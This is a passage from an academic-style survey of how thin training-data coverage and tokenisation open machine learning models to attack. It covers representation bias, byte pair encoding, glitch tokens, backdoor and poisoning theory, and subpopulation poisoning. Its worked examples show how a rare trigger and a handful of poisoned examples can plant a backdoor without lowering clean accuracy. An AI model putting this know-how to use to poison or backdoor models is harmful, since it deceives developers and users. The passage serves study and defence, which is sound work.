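# Training data coverage and tokenisation as attack surfaces in machine learning

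## How training data and tokenisers decide what a model learns

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that a computer fits to examples, called training data, instead of rules that a programmer writes. The *coverage* of a kind of input is how densely the training data sample it, and the lower the coverage, the less the data determine how the model behaves on that input. In language models, the *tokeniser* also creates gaps in coverage. This separate program turns text into a sequence of numbered units, called *tokens*, before the model processes it. Some tokens hardly ever occur in training, and almost any text can also be split into other token sequences that never occur there. Attackers can exploit both kinds of gap by adding training data that fill a gap to their advantage, or by sending a trained model inputs that fall into one.

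### Fitting a model to a sample

Training starts from $N$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a desired output $y_i$. A loss function measures how wrong the model is on one example, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters $\theta$, to bring the average loss down. For a model that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer:

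$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{\log p_\theta(y_1\mid x_1)+\dots+\log p_\theta(y_N\mid x_N)}{N}$$

A language model fits the same mould, with the text so far as the input and the next token as the right answer.

We can divide the examples into subpopulations, groups that share a feature such as a dialect, a diagnosis or a topic. If group $g$ has $n_g$ examples and an average loss of $\mathcal{L}_g$, the average loss over all $N$ examples is $\sum_g (n_g/N)\,\mathcal{L}_g$. A group containing one in every thousand examples has a thousandth of the weight, so a model can do very badly on it while barely changing the average.

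A sample has selection bias when its distribution differs from that of the population it was drawn from. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, distinguish this from representation bias, which means too few examples from some part of the input space, whatever the reason. Fair sampling removes selection bias but can leave representation bias. A group that makes up 5% of the population makes up about 5% of a perfect sample, and the model will still tend to be less robust for that group. Sampling is often unfair as well. Data from smartphone apps miss people without smartphones, and data from Boston may not describe Indianapolis, or Boston thirty years later. About 45% of the 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet, a standard computer vision dataset, come from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh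 and Guttag cite a test in which a classifier trained on ImageNet did worse on categories such as "bridegroom" when the pictures came from Pakistan or India.

Text collections start out skewed, and filtering adds to the skew. An active minority of users writes most of the web, and according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), that minority is disproportionately Western, educated and rich. Developers then run automatic quality filters over the raw text, and a filter fitted to Wikipedia tends to keep prose from wealthy, educated, urban areas and drop minority dialects.

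Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 open corpora for African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English. Their classifier identified it in 0.007% of the documents in RedPajama. Another corpus, C4, exists both with and without a filter based on a list of blocked terms, so comparing the two versions shows that filter's effect. The filter removes about 8% of all documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 37% of those classified as African American Language (from 447,032 to 280,604). These counts are rough. Native speakers who read samples found no identifiable features of the variety in more than half of the texts, many of which were lists of search terms and artists' names, so the true share may be even smaller.

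Overall accuracy will not reveal such a gap, because it is also an average, weighted by group size: $A_{\text{all}}=\sum_g (n_g/N)\,A_g$. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, tested models that classify faces by gender and broke the results down by combinations of demographic attributes with visual conditions such as lighting and image quality. Even after they excluded combinations with too few test images to give a stable figure, one model with 92.34% overall accuracy scored only 65.91% on its worst group.

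Accuracy can also mislead within a single group. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports a subgroup of patients with support devices for whom the model's accuracy was 0.91 but its sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) was 0.15. Its specificity (the share of patients without the condition whom it correctly clears) was 0.98. These figures imply that roughly one patient in twelve in the subgroup had the condition, so labelling every patient healthy would have given an accuracy of about 0.92. The model still ranked patients by risk fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.82 where chance gives 0.5, and a lower decision threshold would probably have caught many more cases.

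Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* that training a model on more examples from a group often does not improve its performance on that group. They trained models further on datasets of fixed size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. A chest X-ray model did equally well on old patients whether or not this further training included any, but a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had none from there. Neither a group's share of the earlier training data nor the model's initial performance on that group reliably predicted which groups would benefit.

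Alloula and colleagues propose that whether a group needs its own training data depends on the model's internal representation. If the model represents two groups similarly, examples of one can stand in for examples of the other, and only well-separated groups need their own data. They prove a restricted version of this, for the case where only the model's last layer changes, and describe their evidence for a causal link as preliminary. If they are right, whether coverage is adequate depends on what the model represents as different, which is much harder to measure than the number of examples. Faulty labels can also look like thin coverage. Suresh and Guttag imagine a hiring model trained on biased human ratings of candidates, where collecting more applications from women would make no difference.

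### Byte pair encoding

A language model processes text as a sequence of entries from a fixed list, the *vocabulary*. Whole words make a poor vocabulary because new ones keep appearing, and single characters make sequences very long. Most current tokenisers use byte pair encoding (BPE) as a compromise. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted this compression method to text. BPE starts from single characters (single bytes in most modern versions) and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token.

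Sennrich and colleagues' toy corpus illustrates this with "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. If we split these words into letters and ignore the paper's end-of-word marker, the pair *e s* occurs 9 times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". The pair *s t* also occurs 9 times, *w e* 8 times, and *l o* and *o w* 7 times each. When pairs tie, the program picks the one it encountered first.

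| Merge | Pair joined | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low |

The pair *w e* initially occurs 8 times but is never merged, because the first merge makes the second "e" of "newest" part of *es*, and the count of *w e* falls to 2. The vocabulary in this example stops at fourteen entries, the ten letters of the corpus plus four merged tokens. A real tokeniser performs tens or hundreds of thousands of merges.

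To encode a new text, the tokeniser splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "lowest", which is not in the corpus, goes from *l o w e s t* to *l o w es t*, then *l o w est*, then *lo w est*, and ends as *low est*. This procedure is deterministic, so each text has one such result, called its *canonical tokenisation*. Other sequences of vocabulary entries, such as *lo w est* and *low es t*, also decode to "lowest" and are called *non-canonical tokenisations*. The toy vocabulary allows three ways to write "low" and three ways to write "est", so "lowest" has nine tokenisations, eight of them non-canonical. Two such words in a row have 81 tokenisations. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes that the number grows exponentially with the length of the text.

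In the notation of Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, the valid tokenisations of a string $x$ over a vocabulary $V$ are

$$\mathcal{T}(x)=\{t\in V^{*} : \operatorname{decode}(t)=x\}$$

and the tokeniser picks out one member of this set. Since developers train language models almost exclusively on canonical sequences, the other members are *out-of-distribution inputs*, that is, inputs of a kind that is rare in or absent from the training data. The text itself may be perfectly ordinary.

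A standard language model gives every token sequence a probability above zero, although the canonical sequences, those the tokeniser actually produces, are an "exponentially sparse" subset, according to *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025). In practice, the model puts most of the probability on sequences like those it was trained on. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) found in experiments that a text's canonical sequence is its most likely tokenisation, with a probability very close to the total for all tokenisations of that text. These findings don't show how well a model responds to an unusual sequence, which has to be tested separately.

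The tokeniser learns its merges from its own training corpus. *TokSuite* (2025) gives the example of the typo "teh", which is more likely to become a single token if the corpus is raw web text with many instances of it than if the corpus is carefully edited prose. Whole languages can be split into many tokens, just as rare words are. Ghosh and Jyothi measure the *fragmentation rate*, the average number of tokens per word, and find that the tokeniser of the Qwen models cuts Bengali, Tamil and Telugu almost into single characters. Among other algorithms, WordPiece chooses merges by a likelihood criterion, and Unigram starts from a large vocabulary and prunes it. Both still depend on frequencies in a corpus, as Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*.

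### Tokens that training does not reach

After the four merges, the toy corpus consists of *low* (five times), *low e r* (twice), *n e w est* (six times) and *w i d est* (three times). Six of the fourteen vocabulary entries (*l*, *o*, *s*, *t*, *es* and *lo*) no longer occur in it, because every instance has become part of a longer token. A model trained on this corpus would have no experience of these six tokens, one of which, *lo*, appears in the non-canonical *lo w est*.

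In a real vocabulary, the single letters also appear elsewhere, but intermediate fragments can remain in the vocabulary after they have disappeared from the tokenised text. Sennrich and colleagues already mention "safeguar", which disappeared from their data because it was always merged into "safeguard", though such symbols caused them no trouble at test time. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a current Qwen vocabulary contains "rastructure", an intermediate step in building "Infrastructure". Deleting the fragment is not a simple fix, because the tokeniser needs it to build the longer token.

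Most language models store a table with one row of numbers per vocabulary entry, the token's *embedding*, and read a token by looking up its row. Training changes a parameter in proportion to its effect on the loss. If a token is absent from the current batch of text, its row has no effect on the model's input, so the gradient there is zero. If the token never appears in the training data, its row keeps its random starting values. Many training recipes also apply weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at every step, so the row fades towards zero instead. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) uses these traces in the embeddings to find such tokens.

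Training does change the output vectors of unused tokens, but the model learns little from it. To predict the next token, the model compares its internal state $h$ with an output vector $u_i$ for every vocabulary entry $i$ and turns the scores into probabilities $p_i$. The gradient of the loss with respect to $u_i$ is $(p_i-1)\,h$ if $i$ is the correct token and $p_i\,h$ if it is not. A token that is never correct only receives the second gradient, so every step pushes its vector away from the current $h$. All unused tokens therefore drift in much the same direction, and the model learns not to produce them without learning what they mean. In some models, the input and output share one table, so the input row moves as well, but this movement carries no more information.

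An *under-trained token* is a vocabulary entry so rare in training that the model handles it badly, and those that cause visible errors are called *glitch tokens*. Leftover fragments are one source. A larger one is probably that developers build the tokeniser and the model separately. They often fit the tokeniser to a smaller dataset, and Alqahtani and colleagues describe how frequently they reuse an existing one for new models and domains without adapting it. Land and Bartolo found that 10 of 993 suspect tokens were under-trained in GPT-NeoX 20B, which shares a training corpus with its tokeniser. In OLMo v1.7 7B, which uses the same tokeniser but was trained on different data, 178 of 993 were under-trained. The two models also differ in size and design, so the data may not explain the whole difference, but it probably explains most of it.

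A string can become a token if it is repeated often enough in one place, even if it is not common across the corpus. In *From Where Words Come*, Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026) found that the vocabulary of StarCoder2, a code model, includes a token that is a long run of placeholder Latin with a typo in it. Few other projects will ever contain that string. Of the 2% of StarCoder2's vocabulary that looked most under-trained, 44% of tokens were all or part of a variable or function name.

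Cleaning the data after fixing the vocabulary has the same effect. Shravan (2026), in *Reversible Foundations*, reports a check of a 131,072-entry vocabulary that turned up a large group of tokens with no occurrences whatever in the training corpus. Among them were the native digits of Indic scripts, because the source texts used Arabic digits even inside Indic passages, and tokens for tab indentation and Windows line endings, which an earlier clean-up of the code had erased. Shravan repaired the corpus with about 4.7 million digit substitutions and a fresh supply of code. (That model computes its input embeddings from each token's bytes and has no lookup table, so an absent token at least gets a vector related to its spelling. The rest of the network has still had no practice with it.)

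### Who can influence each stage

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) divides the life of a language model system into eight stages. Each stage gives different outsiders access to the system.

| Stage | What happens | Who can influence it besides the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Crawling, buying and filtering text | Anyone whose text reaches the corpus; dataset suppliers |
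| Pretraining | The first and longest training, on very large corpora | The same people, through the corpus |
| Post-training | Later tuning for instructions, safety and tool use | Suppliers of example answers or ratings; customers who may fine-tune |
| Packaging | Distribution of weights, tokeniser files and code | Anyone able to alter a file or a software package |
| Retrieval and memory | The system looks up documents while it runs | Authors of those documents |
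| Prompting | Users send requests | Any user |
| Tools and agents | The model's output triggers actions | Authors of tool descriptions and web pages |
| Deployment | Monitoring, updates, logging | Operators and insiders |

Their scheme has no separate stage for fitting the tokeniser, which belongs between data collection and pretraining. Merges depend on frequency counts, so anyone who can add enough text to the tokeniser's corpus can in principle affect which strings become tokens. Once fitted, the tokeniser is a file like any other, and its safety depends on *provenance*, the record of where a piece of data or a model file came from and who could have changed it.

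### Attacks on training and attacks on finished models

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies attacks first by the type of system, predictive or generative, and then by the stage of the attack and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The division between training and deployment matters most here because attackers can exploit thin coverage differently at each stage. In *data poisoning*, the attacker inserts or alters training examples to make the resulting model behave as the attacker wants. The aim may be to make the model useless in general or to get a handful of chosen cases wrong. A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the *trigger*. An attacker has good reason to pick a trigger that is very rare in clean data, because the model then learns how to respond to it almost entirely from the poisoned examples.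 Learning the planted rule also doesn't worsen the model's performance on ordinary inputs, so ordinary tests will not reveal the backdoor.

Once a model is finished, an attacker can change only its input. NIST calls this *evasion*, and the classic example is an image with alterations too small for people to notice. An attacker might also exploit thin coverage by looking for a language, format or token that the training data barely contain. The attacker's access limits which inputs are possible. Text typed into a chat service always gets its canonical tokenisation. To submit a non-canonical one, an attacker must either pass token numbers directly to the model, as people can do with a model they run themselves, or tamper with the tokeniser. A rare token is easier to submit, because typing the right string may be enough.

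Researchers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of test cases in which the attacker's chosen behaviour appears. These rates are hard to compare. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on comparisons of unlike things or on poor measurements. For example, if each attempt at an attack on a model succeeds independently one time in ten, an experimenter who allows ten attempts per request and counts any success will report about 65%, while one who allows a single attempt will report 10%. For a backdoor, researchers also need to report how often the behaviour appears without the trigger. The *poison rate*, the attacker's share of the training data, is ambiguous too, because it can be measured in examples or tokens. A hundred poisoned documents in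 a million are 0.01% of the examples, but about 0.1% of the tokens if each is ten times the usual length.

Thin coverage may not explain all of these attacks. The strongest version of the idea is that poisoning works because the attacker supplies most of what a model learns about some region of inputs, and that unusual inputs defeat finished models because training never determined how to respond to them. The results of Alloula and colleagues are a reason for caution, since they show that a model can do well on a group it has barely trained on. Poison might also succeed through sheer quantity on inputs that clean data cover well, and an attacker with access to a tokeniser file can do damage by altering it, whatever the training data contained.

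Some of the evidence comes from proofs, which show what must happen under assumptions that real systems only partly meet. Controlled training experiments can isolate a cause, but most use models much smaller than commercial ones. Tests of finished models cover the systems people use, but outsiders seldom know what data those systems were trained on. Audits of vocabularies and measurements of the web count weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, while field reports describe attacks but don't show how common they are. Trials of defences provide indirect evidence, because if filling a gap in the data stops an attack, the gap probably helped make the attack possible.

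## Theory: why thinly covered inputs are open to attack

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, work out when a backdoor is mathematically possible. In their framework, a learner sorts inputs into two classes using whichever model from a fixed family $\mathcal{H}$ makes the fewest mistakes on the training set. One model in the family, $h^*$, labels everything correctly. The attacker knows the clean distribution and $h^*$, and picks a trigger that changes an input without changing its true label. The attacker then takes random examples from outside the target class, applies the trigger, gives them the target label and adds them to the training set. The attack succeeds if the resulting model is accurate on clean inputs but assigns the target label to nearly all triggered ones.

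### A backdoor in two dimensions

Suppose each input has two coordinates and the model predicts the sign of $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. The training set has 1,200 clean examples, 300 at each of $x_1=-2,-1,1,2$. In all of them $x_2$ is zero, and the true label is the sign of $x_1$. Any model with $w_1>0$ classifies them all correctly. Because $w_2$ is always multiplied by zero, it doesn't affect any clean prediction and its gradient is zero. The same is true of the gradient for the embedding of a token that never occurs in training.

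The attacker's trigger sets $x_2$ to 1. They add two poisoned examples, $(-1,1)$ and $(-2,1)$, both labelled positive. To fit every example, a model now needs $w_1>0$ and $w_2>2w_1$. A model with weights $(1,3)$ gives the poisoned examples scores of 2 and 1 and still classifies all 1,200 clean examples correctly. It also classifies every negative input as positive when the trigger is present. The poison rate is 2 in 1,202, or 0.17%, and two examples would still be enough if there were a million clean ones, because the clean examples would not constrain $w_2$.

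Now suppose the clean data is spread along the second coordinate, with 100 examples at each combination of the four values of $x_1$ with $x_2=-1,0,1$. The label still depends only on $x_1$. The weights $(1,3)$ now get four of the twelve combinations wrong, $(-1,1)$, $(-2,1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(2,-1)$, so clean accuracy falls to 66.7%. No other weights make the backdoor work on both negative values of $x_1$ with fewer errors on clean data. If the attacker divides the poison evenly between the same two points, the learner will select the backdoored model only when there are more than 400 poisoned examples, a quarter of the training set. Even then, an ordinary test on clean data would reveal the large drop in accuracy.

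Spreading the data doesn't block every trigger, though. All weights with $|w_2|<w_1$ are still perfect on the clean data, so the attacker can set $x_2$ to 10 instead. With weights $(1,0.3)$, the triggered points $(-1,10)$ and $(-2,10)$ again score 2 and 1, clean accuracy is back to 100%, and two poisoned examples are enough. Any trigger value above 2 allows a backdoor here without reducing clean accuracy. With the wider coverage, the attacker has to use a trigger more than twice as large as anything in the clean data, which may be easier to spot.

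A stricter learner could have detected the original attack. Manoj and Blum prove that if the learner is given the margin, the distance separating clean examples from the boundary between the classes, and must find a model that keeps it, then a trigger no larger than the margin leaves some training loss that the learner cannot remove. In the original example the margin is 1, so every example must score at least 1 in the right direction with a weight vector of length at most 1. Only the weights $(1,0)$ meet this requirement on the clean data, and the shortest vector that also fits the poison is $(1,3)$, with a length of about 3.2. However, this defence requires knowing the margin of the clean data before knowing which data are clean.

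### Memorisation capacity

The free weight is a special case of what Manoj and Blum call *memorisation capacity*. This is the largest number $k$ of non-overlapping sets of inputs, $X_1,\dots,X_k$, that the family of models can label in any way at all without affecting clean predictions. For every choice of labels $b_1,\dots,b_k$, there must be a model $\hat h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ with

$$\hat h(x)=b_i\ \text{ for all } x\in X_i,\qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[\hat h(x)=h^*(x)]=1$$

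where $\mathcal{D}$ is the clean distribution. For backdoors, the relevant sets are those an attacker can produce by applying a permitted trigger to inputs outside the target class. If the capacity for such sets is at least one, a backdoor attack exists, and if it is zero, no attack can meet the attacker's goals. A capacity of $k$ allows $k$ different backdoors at once.

On the order of $(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ poisoned examples are enough. Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, $\delta$ is the probability that the whole attack fails, and the VC dimension, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})$, is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. This number of examples doesn't depend on the size of the clean dataset, so the poison rate can be arbitrarily small if the clean dataset is large enough.

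For linear models with $d$ coordinates whose clean data lie in an $s$-dimensional subspace, the capacity is at least $d-s$, which is $2-1=1$ in the worked example. When $d$ is large enough compared with $s$, a random direction will very probably work as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know where the clean data lie. However, the capacity of a linear model is zero if the clean data fill a convex region and all inputs must come from that region. This result doesn't apply to the trigger value of 10, which lies outside the region.

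Even when the training data cover the inputs fully, a model can have room for a backdoor if it is flexible enough. Manoj and Blum consider inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, a true rule that changes label $s$ times along that interval, and models that can change label up to $d$ times. A model can use two spare changes to give a single point a different label. This does not affect clean accuracy, because a single point has zero probability. The capacity is therefore at least $(d-s)/2$, rounded down.

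### Removing poison and learning despite it

A defender can try to delete the poison or to train a model that works despite it. Manoj and Blum prove that these problems are nearly equivalent. They use a robust loss, which counts an example as wrong if any permitted trigger would make the model mislabel it. If a filter keeps almost all of the clean examples and leaves a dataset on which some model has a low robust loss, minimising that loss on the filtered data gives a model that resists backdoors. Conversely, a defender who can train robust models can use them to filter the data. The defender splits the training set at random into two halves, trains a robust model on each, and deletes every example that the model from the opposite half gets wrong. This removes poisoned examples because a robust model ignores the trigger and predicts the true label, which conflicts with the attacker's label.

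The proofs assume plenty of clean data and a robust loss with finite VC dimension. Above all, the defender must know which triggers are possible. The proof that filtering makes robust learning possible allows poison to be up to a third of the training set. The proof of the converse allows up to a sixth, and the robust learner must tolerate twice the actual poison rate. The equivalence concerns how much data the defender needs, and extends to computing time only if the robust loss can be minimised efficiently.

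Under similar assumptions, minimising the robust loss either gives a model without the backdoor or leaves a training loss high enough to reveal the poison. Manoj and Blum tested this with a small neural network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using an X in the corner of the image as the trigger and 0 as the target digit. With 5% poison, ordinary training gave an attack success rate of 100% and a clean test error of 1%. Adversarial training, which alters each training image in the most damaging way it can find within a fixed limit, reduced the attack success rate to 0% with 5% poison and to 5% with 30% poison. The robust training error rose from 9% without poison to 41% with 30% poison, so a defender who knew what error to expect would have noticed. However, the trigger was within the range of alterations used in training, which a defender can't generally count on.

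### The domain adaptation bound

An attacker who can't touch the training data can still look for inputs unlike those in it. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give an upper bound on a model's error in this situation. If a model $h$ has error $\epsilon_S(h)$ on the source distribution $S$, from which its training data come, then its error on a target distribution $T$ satisfies

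$$\epsilon_T(h)\le\epsilon_S(h)+\Delta(S,T)+\lambda$$

$$\Delta(S,T)=\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\left|\Pr_S[h\ne h']-\Pr_T[h\ne h']\right|,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h'\in\mathcal{H}}\left[\epsilon_S(h')+\epsilon_T(h')\right]$$

The divergence $\Delta$ measures how much more (or less) two models in the family can disagree on the target than on the source. The joint error $\lambda$ is the combined error of the single model that does best on both. The bound follows from comparing $h$ with this joint model. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where the joint model is wrong or the two disagree. They disagree at most $\Delta$ more often on the target than on the source, where they disagree only if at least one of them is wrong.

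If the clean inputs in the original worked example are the source and the triggered inputs are the target, the weights $(1,0)$ are right on both, so $\lambda=0$. But the weights $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$ agree on every clean input and disagree on every triggered one, so $\Delta=1$ and the bound allows any error rate. The backdoored model's error on triggered inputs is 50%, because it still classifies the truly positive ones correctly. The model with weights $(1,0)$ has the same bound and makes no errors. A large divergence removes the guarantee on out-of-distribution inputs, but whether the model fails on them depends on which weights training finds, out of the many that fit the data.

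Collecting more of the same data doesn't help much. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a related bound with separate terms for the finite size of the sample, any change in the correct labels, and the change in the inputs. Only the sample-size term shrinks as the source data grow. The bound measures the change in inputs by total variation distance, which reaches its maximum of 1 when two distributions don't overlap. Canonical and non-canonical token sequences never overlap, so the bound gives no guarantee for a non-canonical tokenisation, even of an ordinary sentence. The divergence $\Delta$ can be much smaller, because it counts only differences that would make models in the family disagree. This fits the proposal by Alloula and colleagues that a group needs its own data only if the model represents it as different.

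A defender can estimate $\Delta$ from unlabelled samples of both distributions, but $\lambda$ depends on the correct answers for the target. If the same input has different correct answers in the two settings, $\lambda$ can be large, and a model may then do badly on the target even when its source error and the divergence are both zero.

### Why accuracy on rare cases can require memorisation

One natural way to resist poison is to limit how much any single example can change the model. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why this can be expensive. Feldman counts the label of an example as memorised if the model usually gets it right after training on the example but usually wouldn't have without it. For a learning algorithm $A$, a dataset $S$ and the $i$-th example, the degree of memorisation is

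$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

where $S^{\setminus i}$ is the dataset without that example.

Suppose the data have a long tail, meaning many subpopulations that are each rare but together make up a substantial share. A training set of $n$ examples will then contain many singletons, the only examples of their subpopulations. Some come from groups that make up about $1/n$ of the population and may well turn up again. Others are freaks that will practically never recur. The learner can't tell which is which from one example. Memorising the label helps in the former case and does little harm in the latter, so the best policy is to memorise them all. Feldman proves that

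$$\mathrm{err}(A)\ge\mathrm{opt}+\tau_1\cdot\mathbf{E}[\text{number of singletons that } A \text{ gets wrong}]$$

where $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest error any algorithm can achieve and $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation seen exactly once.

Feldman illustrates this with 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations, where the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are singletons, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. With ten equally likely labels, a learner that guesses on singletons gets nine in ten wrong, which adds $0.17\times0.47\times0.9$, or about 7 percentage points, to an optimal error of about 15%. The effect depends on the long tail, because ignoring singletons adds almost no error if hardly any subpopulations have frequencies near $1/n$.

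Even singletons that may be mislabelled are worth memorising, provided the given label is more likely to be right than any other. An attacker can exploit this because a poisoned singleton looks just like a rare genuine example. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, likewise describes mislabelled and useless examples in the tail as indistinguishable from valuable ones.

Feldman uses uniform stability to show the conflict with poison resistance. An algorithm has this property if replacing any one training example changes the probabilities of its predictions, on any input, by at most $\gamma$. This protects against small amounts of poison, and certified defences offer broadly similar guarantees, but it also prevents the algorithm from memorising any label to a degree greater than $\gamma$. With ten classes, 5,000 subpopulations and a $\gamma$ of one half, Feldman calculates an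 extra error of about 1.5 percentage points for a population with 50,000 examples and about 3.5 points for one with 10,000. If a single training set contains both populations, the same protection adds more than twice as much error for the smaller one.

There is some evidence that real models lose accuracy when memorisation is limited. Differentially private training protects privacy by limiting the influence of each example, which also limits memorisation. Feldman cites results from 2017 in which it reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, though better techniques could close some of that gap. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later found that removing memorised images from training sets significantly reduced accuracy, and that many of these images helped the model with visually similar test images. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through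 Composition* (2025) extends the argument to combinations of rare features, which would mean that limiting memorisation reduces accuracy even further.

Feldman's argument doesn't prove that accurate models must be easy to poison, because it doesn't show that uniform stability is the only way to resist poisoning. A defender with good provenance records could reject a false example without limiting what the model memorises from genuine ones. Manoj and Blum also point out that their notion of memorisation differs from Feldman's, since it concerns the capacity left over after the model has learned the real task, including its rare cases.

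### The extra data that robustness can need

A training set large enough for ordinary accuracy may still be too small for accuracy under attack. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for two classes with normally distributed inputs. Each input has $d$ coordinates, and its class shifts each coordinate up or down by about 1. The noise in each coordinate is of the order of $d^{1/4}$. An attacker may change every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$.

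With 10,000 coordinates, the noise in each is about ten times the signal (ignoring constants). A classifier that uses one labelled example as its weight vector still has an error of at most 1%, because it combines weak evidence from all 10,000 coordinates. But its weights are mostly noise, with a typical size of 10, and an attacker can shift every coordinate against the sign of its weight by up to $\varepsilon$. The signal contributes about 10,000 to the score and the attacker can remove about $100{,}000\,\varepsilon$, so an $\varepsilon$ of around 0.1 is enough to flip the label. Averaging 100 examples reduces the noise in the weights to about the size of the signal, and the same attack then removes only a small part of the score.

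In general, the number of examples $n$ needed for robustness satisfies

$$\frac{c}{\log d}\le\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}\le c'$$

for constants $c$ and $c'$. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, robustness therefore takes roughly $\sqrt d$ times as much data as ordinary accuracy, and the lower limit applies to every possible learning algorithm.

The result depends on the type of data. In a second model, where every clean coordinate is either $-1$ or $+1$, linear classifiers again need far more data to be robust, but rounding each coordinate to the nearer value before classifying removes the need for extra data. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why robustness is easier on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. Adversarially trained networks reached about 90% accuracy under attack on MNIST. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, a network fitted its training images almost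 perfectly even under attack, but its accuracy on test images was 47% under attack and about 87% without it.

The additional data need not have labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the error under attack into ordinary error and a stability term, which measures whether small changes to the input alter the prediction. A developer can reduce the stability term without knowing the right answers. However, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, prove that more data can widen the difference in ordinary accuracy between robust and standard models before eventually narrowing it.

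### How well deep networks fit the assumptions

| Result | Main assumptions | Fit to deep networks |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation capacity | Some model in the family is perfect; training error is a reliable guide to true error across the family | Ample spare capacity, but the usual theory does not explain why they generalise |
| Domain adaptation bound | A fixed family of models, with one that does well on both distributions | The bound holds, but a very flexible family can make it too loose to be useful |
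| Long-tail argument | Distinct subpopulations, each with one label; learning one example affects the rest of its group | Plausible, with direct support from image datasets |
| Data needed for robustness | Simple artificial distributions; small changes to every coordinate | Real images are more complicated, though CIFAR10 shows a similar gap |

Deep networks have the capacity to memorise their training data. Feldman notes that they can reach over 90% training accuracy on ImageNet even when all the labels are random. This capacity undermines Manoj and Blum's guarantees, which rely on limited VC dimension to ensure that a model with few training errors also makes few errors on new data. For this reason, they state that their detection result does not automatically cover deep learning. The MNIST trial suggests that the approach can work where the theory does not apply, but it is a small test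 on an easy dataset.

Feldman's theorem assumes that a model's prediction on one example is linked to its predictions on the rest of that example's subpopulation. Feldman proves that this link holds for certain linear classifiers in very high dimensions, and argues that neural networks should behave similarly because their last layers have some properties of linear and nearest-neighbour methods. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes it as unclear how far the theoretical results on memorisation extend to more typical datasets.

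In a language model with a separate input table, the closest counterpart to the free weight in the worked example is the embedding row of a token that never occurs in clean text. Poisoned documents containing the token can set that row without any counteracting updates from clean data. The remaining layers process every token, so clean data constantly constrain them. The theorems do not determine how much poison is needed to build a backdoor through those shared layers, so this has to be measured by experiment.

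## Poisoning experiments aimed at small groups in the data

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack in which the attacker chooses a subpopulation, such as an age group or a cluster of similar photographs, and poisons the training data so that the model misclassifies ordinary members of that group but stays accurate on everything else. Unlike a backdoor, the attack needs no trigger. The attacker can add examples but can't see or change the developer's own data. They have a separate sample from the same source, and in most of the experiments they also know the model's design.

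### Choosing a group and matching poison to it

The attacker can pick a group in two ways. FeatureMatch defines groups by annotations, for example everyone of a given race in a given age band. ClusterMatch needs no annotations. The attacker trains a model on their own sample, records its internal representation of each example, and sorts those representations into 100 clusters.

To make the poison, the attacker takes genuine members of the group from the attacker's own sample and gives them all the same wrong label. If the developer's training set contains $m$ members of the group, the attacker adds $\alpha m$ poisoned ones. Half of the group's examples are then mislabelled when $\alpha=1$, and two-thirds when $\alpha=2$. Apart from their labels, the poisoned examples look like any others.

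Let $F(x)=1$ for members of the group, and let $f$ and $f'$ be the models trained without and with the poison. Jagielski and colleagues measure

$$\text{target damage}=\Pr[f'(x)\ne y\mid F(x)=1]-\Pr[f(x)\ne y\mid F(x)=1]$$

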